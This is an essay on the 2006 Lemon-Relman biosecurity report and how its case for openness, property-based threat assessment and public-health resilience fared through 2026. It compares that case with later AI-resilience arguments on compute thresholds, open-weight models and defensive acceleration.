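# The 2006 Lemon-Relman Biosecurity Report and the Case for Societal Resilience to AI

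## What the 2006 report recommended, and why it refused to write a list

The US National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) examines how advances in biology might make new weapons possible and what governments and scientists could do about it. A committee of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine wrote the report, which is informally called the Lemon-Relman report after the committee's co-chairs, Stanley Lemon of the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston and David Relman of Stanford University. The committee declined to list the threats it expected because it thought any list would soon be out of date. It favored open science and wanted a much better capacity to detect and treat disease of any origin. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since made a similar case about their own field.

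In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. According to the National Academies report, 22 people caught anthrax, five of them died and 10,286 people received preventive treatment. Congress responded largely with restriction, which means limiting who can obtain dangerous materials or information. A 1996 law already required the Department of Health and Human Services to supervise transfers between laboratories of "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. By the National Academies committee's summary, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. It also barred certain people from possessing the listed agents, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended control from transfer to possession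 by requiring laboratories to register and secure what they held and the FBI to check the backgrounds of people with access.

Locks and background checks control access to samples much better than access to knowledge, and a great deal of biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve beneficial or harmful ends. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* had addressed this problem in 2004. Its committee named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before anyone ran them, such as work that would defeat a vaccine or make a pathogen spread more easily. It proposed that researchers flag such projects on a form they already sent to a local biosafety committee, which would refer hard cases to a national panel. Journals would decide for themselves whether a finished paper was too risky to print in full. The committee accepted the select agent laws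 but warned officials not to apply them so strictly that they held back legitimate work on vaccines and treatments. However, its report covered only microbes and dealt mostly with oversight in the United States.

### A charge to look ahead, and no list

The National Academies gave the 2006 committee a broader job. It had to examine where biology and neighboring fields such as materials science were heading over the next five to ten years, and how hostile users might exploit the results. It also had to identify the capabilities that would let individuals or states master these technologies, and recommend what security agencies, scientists and health officials would need to anticipate, prevent and respond to misuse.

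The National Academies committee declined to provide a ranked list of future threats, although it knew readers might reasonably expect one. It wrote that the useful life of any such list would be "months, not years", and cited recent surprises as evidence. RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes, met with doubt and criticism in 2001. *Science* magazine named it breakthrough of the year in 2002, and by October 2004 a company had announced the first clinical trial of a drug based on it. The polymerase chain reaction, a DNA-copying technique that most biotechnologists could no longer work without, had also arrived with little warning. The committee added that nobody could know where the next advance would happen, since countries with little previous reputation in biotechnology were investing heavily in it.

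This argument about forecasting is sound but limited. A few surprises weaken confidence that a list is complete, but they do not make everything unpredictable. The committee did not think they did, and it expected smallpox and most other listed agents to stay dangerous.

The committee sorted technologies into four groups by what they let people do, rather than listing them. The first group is used to acquire new biological or molecular diversity, such as libraries of small molecules that chemists screen in bulk for possible medicines. The second is for directed design, where the builder knows in advance what to make. For example, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed DNA circuits, ordered the DNA over the internet and put it into *E. coli*. The third is used to understand and manipulate whole biological systems, and includes the RNA interference drug just mentioned,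 which turns off proteins that contribute to vision loss. The fourth is for production, delivery and "packaging", and includes inhalable insulin.

An analyst can use the scheme to ask which group an unfamiliar technique belongs to and what it might combine with. But the scheme does not rank dangers or specify materials that a laboratory must lock up. It could guide analysts' attention but not serve the legal function of the select agent list, which the committee did not propose to abolish.

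### The case for openness

In its first recommendation, the National Academies committee endorsed the free and open exchange of information in the life sciences "to the maximum extent possible". It wrote that restricting the flow of information was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and likely to weaken security, because defenders need the information too.

Countermeasures often come from unrelated fields in ways nobody can plan. Techniques from chip manufacturing led to dense DNA arrays, and work on gene silencing in plants led to possible human drugs. The committee's best example of the benefits of sharing data was SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. Within six weeks, scientists had isolated the virus and posted its complete sequence online, so laboratories around the world could start developing diagnostic tests and looking for drugs. This is good evidence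 for sharing data in a natural outbreak, but weaker evidence for publishing a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, which may help attackers more than defenders.

The National Academies committee also doubted that restriction was feasible, because pathogens are harder to control than the materials for nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature, and making them takes large plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors can count the material, and international monitoring covers some 1,100 sites. Most pathogens, by contrast, occur in nature, they reproduce, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have good reasons to keep them. The committee described a spectrum from nuclear weapons to cyber weapons, with nonproliferation getting steadily harder toward the cyber end. It put biology toward that end, especially because DNA synthesis was turning genetic material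 into information.

Controls on information would have to cover a vast number of scientists in many disciplines, most of them doing work that would never interest anyone running a weapons program. Much of the knowledge was already public, or came from countries outside US control. Controls would also be expensive. The committee cited an estimate that secrecy had cost the US nuclear weapons program about $1 trillion between 1940 and 1996. That estimate is rough, because the government never tracked the cost and the figure is based on an official rule of thumb that classified work costs 20 percent more.

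In 2005 the health department asked a leading journal to withhold or alter a paper that modeled a toxin attack on the US milk supply. The request brought the paper far more attention, and some of its content had already appeared in the *New York Times*. The committee admitted that people disagreed about whether the paper should have been published at all. It also noted that few biologists had any experience of secret research, and it feared that armed guards and security checks would deter good people from biodefense work.

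The committee still accepted that some research might need to be restricted. It reaffirmed a 1985 directive from President Reagan that leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless national security requires control, in which case the research is classified. It thought explicit recipes for making and delivering a weapon might deserve suppression, but it "labored without much success" to define the circumstances that would justify restriction. This is a gap, because a policy of openness with rare exceptions needs somebody who can recognize the exceptions. The committee could only point to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new federal panel that the 2004 report had proposed and that had just begun work.

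As part of the same recommendation, the committee wanted officials to test whether biosecurity rules did more good than harm, and it doubted that some would pass. One rule extended select agent security requirements to US-funded laboratories abroad, including in places where the pathogen might be endemic and easy to find. The committee thought this would probably lead to fewer foreign collaborators and less knowledge of how the disease behaves at its source. It also asked the United States to keep welcoming and training foreign scientists.

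### Properties in place of names

The doubts about forecasting apply to the select agent system, since controls based on a list share the list's weaknesses. In its second recommendation, the committee calls for a broader view of the "threat spectrum", its term for all possible biological threats, listed or not. It says officials should consider the intrinsic properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and how technology might alter them.

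The National Academies committee found the existing list too narrow. US biodefense concentrated on a small number of agents, partly because states had developed them as weapons in the 20th century. The list omitted synthetic organisms and bioregulators, small compounds that act on systems such as the immune and nervous systems. The committee also wondered whether the filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, belonged on the list, given how difficult and dangerous they are to work with. It worried too that a list can create "an unwarranted sense of security because of what is not on it".

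The existing system already took properties into account. Before listing an agent, the health secretary had to consider how badly it harms people, how contagious it is and what treatments exist. But those factors mostly affect whether an agent is listed, and after that the rules apply to it by name. The committee wanted experts to keep assessing these factors for things that no list mentioned.

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoid the need for an exhaustive list by defining their bans by purpose. They cover any biological agent or toxic chemical unless its holder has a permitted use for it, so they also apply to newly invented agents. The chemical treaty does contain lists, but inspectors use these to determine what to verify, and they do not limit the ban. Bans based on purpose are harder to enforce because inspectors can check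 what someone has more easily than why they have it, and the biological treaty has no inspection system.

The committee still saw a use for lists, because anyone with a limited budget has to set priorities. It suggested that research, disease surveillance, drug development and intelligence might each need a separate list. It also asked for regular reassessment and independent review of the PATRIOT Act and related rules.

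### Expert advice and a distributed watch

The committee thought the intelligence agencies had too few people capable of constant reassessment. The agencies employed few analysts with training in the life sciences and moved those few from post to post. The third recommendation therefore calls for a permanent, independent scientific advisory group, established by statute and with its own budget. The nearest existing body, a Defense Intelligence Agency panel called Bio-Chem 2020, met three or four times a year, and the agency's director could dissolve it at any time.

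The fourth recommendation is to promote a shared sense of responsibility among scientists worldwide. The committee endorsed the two weapons treaties as statements of international norms but said they were not a solution. It supported codes of ethics and conduct, though it conceded that little was known about whether they work, and it put more trust in education and the example of senior scientists. It also wanted support for peaceful biotechnology in poorer countries, where elaborate rules about select agents could divert money from treating the sick.

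Part 4d of this recommendation is the least conventional idea in the report. The National Academies committee imagined a worldwide network of scientists who would talk to a colleague whose work looked careless and tell the national authorities if it looked sinister. The committee compared this network with the mammalian immune system, which recognizes, fights and remembers invaders without central direction. It favored decentralization because the technologies were changing quickly and spreading everywhere, and no global regulator was in prospect.

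ProMED-mail, an internet service founded in 1994, was a working model. Anyone can report a disease outbreak on it, and expert moderators screen the reports before posting them. By 2006 it reached more than 30,000 subscribers in at least 150 countries and had carried some of the earliest reports of SARS. A parallel service might take reports of, say, laboratory purchases with no identifiable scientific aim.

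The committee acknowledged that scientists might accuse rivals out of spite, or keep quiet for fear that a report would be traced to them. It also recognized that a public posting might instruct a malicious reader. Moderators would have to screen for that as well, which puts a small restriction inside a proposal for openness. The committee did not expect colleagues' disapproval to deter a terrorist. It hoped only that an alert profession would raise the risks for an offender working among legitimate scientists. ProMED-mail's record gives that hope modest support at best, because a covert experiment does not produce patients whom any doctor can see and report, as an outbreak does.

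### Preparing for the attack that gets through

The committee could not think of a major category of technology that people had never used for hostile purposes. It concluded that malevolent use of biology was a "virtual inevitability", so its fifth recommendation was to strengthen public health and the country's ability to respond and recover. Later writers call this resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand, detect, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source.

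Such a defense is attractive because it does not require guessing which weapon will be used. The National Academies committee noted that many of the tools for natural outbreaks would also work against a deliberate one, even one with an engineered pathogen, and that spending on them would benefit public health even if no major attack ever came. Defense against nuclear weapons has no comparable benefit if no attack comes.

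The committee was unimpressed by the country's progress since 2001 and called current efforts "woefully ineffective". Nobody knew who would be in control after an attack, and responsibility was split among departments. Homeland Security looked for pathogens in the environment, Health and Human Services diagnosed human disease, and Agriculture was partly responsible for animal disease.

For early detection, the committee favored monitoring emergency room visits and prescriptions for unusual patterns. It was warier of environmental sensors, which it said officials should deploy only with solid evidence that they work. It also wanted better-trained physicians and faster bedside tests, because treatment depends on a specific diagnosis. In the first anthrax case of 2001, for example, Larry Bush, an infectious-disease specialist in Florida, found rod-shaped bacteria in a patient, soon became convinced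 that they were anthrax, and alerted the county health department.

The report's most forward-looking recommendations concern drugs and vaccines. The National Academies committee asked for treatments that act against broad classes of pathogen, at a time when no broad-spectrum antiviral was on the market. It also asked for generic vaccine platforms, meaning development methods that scientists could quickly adapt to an unforeseen pathogen, because the usual process takes many years from laboratory to license and would be too slow in an emergency.

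Large drug companies had little reason to develop products whose only buyer might be the government. The Bush administration's $5.6 billion BioShield program promised to buy successful products, but the committee saw no evidence that this had solved the problem, because the big firms doubted the government's reliability as a partner and worried about liability. The committee asked for "suitable incentives" without designing any, and admitted that it was not clear who would do the work. It added that success would depend on science free of excessive restriction, which links the fifth recommendation to the first.

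### The web of protection

The National Academies committee used fire protection to explain how its measures fit together. Cities protect people with a mixture of fire codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants, trucks and insurance, rather than a fire truck on every block. Some of these keep fires from starting, others limit the damage, and insurance helps pay for what burns. The committee wanted the same for biology and called it a "web of protection", made up of many overlapping measures, none of which is enough alone. The comparison works well for overlap but less well for adversaries, who, unlike fires, can seek out weak points.

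The committee's proposed protections included some restrictions, namely classification where national security required it and treaties that ban whole classes of weapon. The committee also wrote that preventing malevolent acts is "far more appealing than treatment and remediation". *Study calls for safeguards against misuse of advances in life sciences* (2006), a news item from Virginia Tech, one committee member's university, put vigilance among scientists and a wider view of the threat first, followed by stronger public health.

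Public health was the last of the five recommendations, and the committee did not rank it above the others. The committee came closest to naming a priority when it discussed coordination. It wrote that a way to integrate the responses of many government agencies would be "perhaps the most necessary" tool, but designing one was well beyond its charge.

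## How the advice fared from 2006 to 2025

A National Academies committee can only advise, so the US government was free to ignore the 2006 report. Over the next few years, others partly agreed with the committee. In December 2008, a commission established by Congress warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that they could get a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. D'Agostino and Martin (2009) responded to that commission in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. Like the 2006 committee, they thought that banning dual-use biotechnology was not a reasonable option. But they wanted funders to make grants conditional on biosafety compliance, and they favored widespread air sampling, which the committee had been wary of.

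### Openness and the bird flu papers

The first hard test of the committee's case for openness came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams said they wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics thought the teams' papers could help someone start a pandemic.

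The 2006 committee had left such cases to the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board advised the two journals to leave out the methods. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, it reversed its advice, though six of its 18 voting members still objected to one of the papers. Both appeared in full within months. Nobody is known to have misused them, but such misuse would be rare in any case, so this is only weak evidence that publication was wise. The episode exposes a weakness in the 2006 advice. The experts who had to recognize the exceptions to openness gave opposite answers a few months apart, and they saw the work only after the teams had finished it.

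WRVO's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short*, a public radio story, describes another National Academies report, from 2017. Its committee found that journal editors still had no process for asking the government about a worrying manuscript, and that no international organization had taken on the problem. It also found that biologists knew little about biosecurity because universities did not teach it systematically. Universities and governments had barely tried the fourth recommendation of 2006, so its merits remain largely unknown.

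Open reporting worked better, at least for outbreaks. ProMED-mail, the outbreak-reporting service that the 2006 committee took as a model, published a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 30, 2019, a day before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the cases from China.

### Twenty years to drop the list

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute. Federal agencies had to review any project that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The 2006 committee had distrusted this kind of list. According to WRVO, the 2017 committee found that the approach missed some real dangers and held up some harmless research. The policy also did not apply to scientists who worked without government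 money.

Later policies added to this system. A 2014 policy gave universities duties, and 2017 guidance covered work that might create a pandemic pathogen. In May 2024 the White House merged all of these into one policy. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the result as a shift toward regulating the expected consequences of research. The shift was partial, because one category of research was still defined by named agents. A second category, with stricter review, covered any pathogen that researchers might enhance enough to threaten a pandemic. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review.

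The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to replace it. The order also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months.

The current rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and describes "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It keeps the seven kinds of experiment from 2012 almost unchanged as seven outcomes, but applies them to any microorganism or toxin capable of causing harm. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks or substantially risks one of these outcomes and could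 have "significant negative societal consequences". If an outcome is only a possibility, a new independent board must first advise that the project falls outside the ban. The select agent rules remain in force, so the law on possessing pathogens still uses a list.

The second recommendation of 2006, to look at dangerous properties rather than names, has reached federal funding rules after twenty years. It came with a ban that fits poorly with the first recommendation, on openness. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which objects that the broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New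 U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

This objection bears on the advice itself because a scientist can check a list in advance to see whether a rule applies, but a rule based on properties requires a judgment about what an experiment might produce. Under the new policy, a scientist who fails to recognize and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The 2006 committee wanted experts to weigh properties when they set priorities, which is easier than writing those properties into an enforceable rule.

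Much also depends on guidance that the funding agencies have to write. One passage of the U.S. Government policy gives them 120 days to do so, and another gives them 180. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that research the National Institutes of Health paused in June 2025 stays suspended until the guidance is final.

### BioWatch and the evidence for sensors

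The 2006 committee wanted solid evidence before officials deployed environmental sensors, but the Department of Homeland Security was already running a network of them. The network, called BioWatch, began in 2003 and draws air through filters in more than 30 cities. Technicians collect the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few pathogens, including anthrax. Results take 12 to 36 hours.

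The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined BioWatch in *Biosurveillance* (2015). BioWatch produced 149 alerts from 2003 through 2014, and none came from an attack. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. The relative lives naturally in the environment, but scientists had no reason to find out how common it was before BioWatch. New tests and a stricter cutoff seem to have helped, since there were no alerts in 2013 or 2014. But a stricter cutoff generally makes a test more likely to miss a real pathogen.

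The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) lists the 2004 Super Bowl and the 2008 Democratic convention among the events that the false alarms threatened to disrupt. Health officials rightly disregarded the alert each time, but a warning system is of little use if officials have learned to discount its warnings.

GAO also concluded that Homeland Security could not show what BioWatch could detect. The department said the system would detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but in 12 years it had never set the performance standards needed to check this. Testing is difficult because nobody can release live anthrax in a city, so the department relied on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. A department official replied that BioWatch was the only system designed to detect a deliberate release and that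 it could give warning before people fell ill, which explains why officials want such a system but doesn't show that BioWatch works.

By 2015 the BioWatch network had cost about $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, and was costing nearly $87 million a year. In 2012 GAO reported that an automated successor would cost an estimated $5.8 billion over its lifetime, and Homeland Security canceled it in 2014. GAO's *Biodefense* reports that another proposed upgrade used sensors that could not tell pollen or dust from dangerous agents. A bipartisan commission later concluded that BioWatch had failed and that its replacements had failed or were failing, according to Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*.

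BioWatch's list of agents also went out of date, as such lists usually do. WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that in 2021 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that BioWatch could detect only 6 of 14 agents known to be threats, because nobody had updated it after a 2017 threat assessment. The third recommendation of 2006 called for better assessment, but that did not help here because the program did not act on it.

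BioWatch is still running. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers $35 million for local operations, and field workers still collect filters by hand from more than 600 units. The committee's advice on sensors looks sound, and DHS had that advice for most of this time.

### Vaccines in eleven months

COVID-19 tested both parts of the fifth recommendation, on vaccine platforms and on public health.

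Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. By January 13, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for a vaccine made of messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, 66 days after the genome appeared. Developing and authorizing a vaccine usually takes many years, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

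This is strong evidence for generic platforms, and for sharing data, since the designers worked from a published sequence. However, researchers already knew from work on two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, which protein to target and how to stabilize it. A vaccine against an unfamiliar kind of pathogen would probably have taken longer. A platform also speeds up design much more than testing, which took most of the eleven months.

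Government money also helped. The Defense Department's research agency had begun funding Moderna's work in 2013, and in 2020 the government agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This solved the incentive problem that the committee had left open, but only for one emergency. Broad antiviral drugs, which the committee had also wanted, made less progress. Paxlovid, the first highly effective pill for COVID-19, received authorization only in December 2021.

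### Why the warning came late

Detection went much worse. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues blame three mistaken assumptions behind the US system: that patients would turn up in clinics before a disease had spread widely, that tests for known pathogens would be enough, and that other countries would give prompt warning. The virus was probably spreading in several US cities by late January 2020, weeks before health officials acted.

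Some of the 2006 report's advice fared poorly. The committee had favored monitoring emergency room visits for unusual patterns, and by 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a system that did so. But COVID-19 arrived at the height of flu season, and doctors did not routinely test patients with flu symptoms to confirm that they had flu. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the early cases did not stand out from the normal seasonal pattern, and that the system confirmed only what clinicians already knew. Such monitoring works poorly for a new disease that resembles a common one, or that people spread before they feel ill.

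The testing failure had more to do with government. Until late February, the FDA did not let hospital and university laboratories use their own tests on patients without emergency authorization. The only authorized test, from the CDC, gave invalid results because it was contaminated during manufacturing. South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States, January 20. It already had a procedure for authorizing tests in an emergency, quickly brought in private laboratories, and contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. US laboratories had the same technology. The contrast supports the 2006 committee's view that coordination among agencies was perhaps the most necessary tool, which the United States still lacked 14 years later.

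BioWatch played no part, because it was designed to detect known agents in an aerosol attack. Sewage was more informative. Studies found viral RNA in it four to seven days before cases surged, and the CDC built a national network to monitor it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that this network also tests mostly for known pathogens, although sequencing everything in a sample could reveal unexpected ones.

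### Money between crises

Preparedness tends to decay because its costs recur every year, while its benefits are hard to see unless something goes wrong. After a disaster, Congress votes emergency money for staff, laboratories and contracts. When the money runs out, those programs have to compete for funding with needs that voters can see. Vaccine plants and teams of trained analysts are also hard to rebuild once they close or disband.

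One example is the wastewater network, which the CDC launched in September 2020 and health officials now also use to track measles and bird flu. In May 2026 its funding was due to run out unless Congress added more, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). BioWatch, which has a much weaker record, was still offering grants that summer. Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which had run BioWatch, no longer exists. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a post on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the department dispersed the office's staff and functions, and that a civil service coordinator will oversee work that an assistant secretary used to lead.

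The cuts to vaccine platforms were deliberate, not the result of neglect. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. But messenger RNA vaccines had sharply reduced severe illness and death from COVID-19, and they had provided the best evidence for the 2006 committee's advice on vaccines.

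The committee is a little responsible for the decay, since it asked for lasting capacity without designing a way to fund it in years without an emergency. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, with money committed for several years, automatic increases in an emergency and matching grants for states. Such a fund could protect monitoring and testing from neglect, but it would help less if an administration decided it did not want the capacity.

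## How the same argument came to be made about AI

COVID-19 helped shape an influential early version of the argument about artificial intelligence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favor defenders over attackers. Much of his section on biology would have been familiar to the 2006 committee, including early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that laboratories could produce within a month. Balvi, a fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, was already paying for vaccine research, cheap tests and air filtering, provided the projects were open source.

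Buterin prefers defense partly for political reasons. Where attacking is easy, people look to a strong central power for protection, and he distrusts plans that depend on a few powerful people behaving well. His example of the alternative is Switzerland, which can survive with a weak central government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The 2006 committee had no such theory and did not ask whether each technology favored attackers. Buterin concedes that his division of technologies into offensive and defensive is imprecise, but the idea still spread. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reported in its interview with him that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had begun a program inspired by his essay.

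Critics in the AI safety community replied that there might not be time to build good defenses. If AI surpassed humans within a few years, society would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling objection, and in *d/acc* (2025) he added two restraints. One was legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. He regarded both restraints as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

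Other writers argued for resilience without relying on Buterin's politics. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues observed that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows. They proposed complementing such controls with "adaptation", meaning reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can do this by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage.

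Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), went further and made resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". The two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Buterin, by contrast, thinks AI may be a new kind of mind that could exterminate humanity. The three still agree on much of the remedy, which counts in its favor because it suggests that governments can act without first settling what AI is. Their agreement is incomplete, though. A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club lists four groups of measures in the Princeton essay, and one of them assumes that AI stays under human control.

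The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discussed resilience in a more official setting. The panel distinguished between measures that help a society resist harm, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterward. It treated these measures as an addition to safeguards on the models, which is closer to the 2006 committee's web of protection than to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

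In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic forecasts but thought AI's cyber and biological risks justified extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not object to every control. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

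A month later, OpenAI adopted some of the same language in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI to develop drugs and vaccines, detect outbreaks earlier and improve the response to them. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research group, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses against AI risk and said it must become central.

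These writers' arguments resemble the 2006 committee's closely enough to compare premise by premise, but there is no documented influence. Buterin's 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay and OpenAI's plan do not mention the committee's report. Buterin traces d/acc to "differential technology development", an idea from the effective altruism movement that Oxford researchers set out in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor draw mainly on the history of computer security.

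### Lists expire

The 2006 committee wrote that a list of future biological threats would be useful for "months, not years". AI laws seldom name dangerous models, but many use a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 used the same number in 2025 to define a "frontier model". Developers can estimate the number before training begins, and at the time it was a fair guide to which models would be most capable.

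The threshold of 10^26 training operations has become a poor way to identify the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. A rule based on the threshold alone would therefore miss some of the models it was written for, and would still cover a less capable model that was trained inefficiently. Legislators could lower the threshold, but then the rule would cover a growing number of harmless models as training became more efficient.

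The threshold lasted up to three years, longer than the committee expected a list of pathogens to last. By January 2025, Buterin had noticed that such thresholds could become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin thought the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million. Newer models were also doing more of their computing when answering questions, which a threshold based on training cost does not count.

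One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and is closer to a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set limits based partly on this loss and promise not to pass each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Kaplan welcomed the discussion and published Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, and that companies could easily game it. US funding rules for pathogen research ran into a similar difficulty when they moved from naming pathogens to describing research outcomes, because a measure that tracks the danger more closely also leaves more room to dispute what it covers.

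### Knowledge spreads beyond any one country's control

The 2006 committee doubted that the United States could contain biological knowledge, and it contrasted pathogens with nuclear materials. Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the same contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed treaties, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been partly enforceable only because a bomb requires hard-to-get material such as enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck in AI, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

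Their main evidence is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer releases such a model, it cannot take it back. They say publicly available AI is "at most a few months" behind the frontier. If restrictions can delay access only that long, they argue, governments should use the time to prepare for the capability to become widely available.

They also think that a government committed to restriction would have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight models, then on paid access to closed ones, and perhaps on the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. This is a reasonable request, but their own historical examples give mixed support to the fear that controls would keep growing. A 1995 bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet, and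 Congress narrowed it before passing it. Courts and officials eventually undid most of that decade's government controls on encryption software. But the FBI's surveillance powers grew after terrorists took up dynamite, and those powers lasted.

Training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, which few companies can make, so the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too strong. Buterin relies on this bottleneck when he proposes a pause through hardware. He expects the approach to keep working as the technology changes, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power for several generations. Controlling chips can delay the next model, but it does much less about one that people have already downloaded. The two positions therefore conflict only if a government expects the delay to be permanent rather than a way to gain time, and neither Buterin nor the Princeton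 authors think it could be permanent.

Much then depends on how long the gap lasts and how defenders use it. A few months is plenty of time to patch a web browser but far too little to equip every hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the gap in their essay, and its length may differ between tasks such as writing software and designing proteins.

### Openness equips defenders

The 2006 committee favored openness "to the maximum extent possible" because defenders need information too. The main precedent for AI is computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue improved without restrictions on access to computers or the internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster repairs, and they paid outsiders who reported flaws.

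Their most telling example is software that finds flaws automatically. A "fuzzer" feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and for years such tools have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and attackers did, but defenders gained more because they funded much of the development and had better access to the systems under test. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has already adapted to one superhuman capability in this field without extraordinary controls.

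The precedent is real but less reassuring than it first appears. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. A fuzzer may show that a program crashes, but a skilled person usually still has to work out how to exploit the crash. A language model can help with that step too, so it may enable more attackers than fuzzers did.

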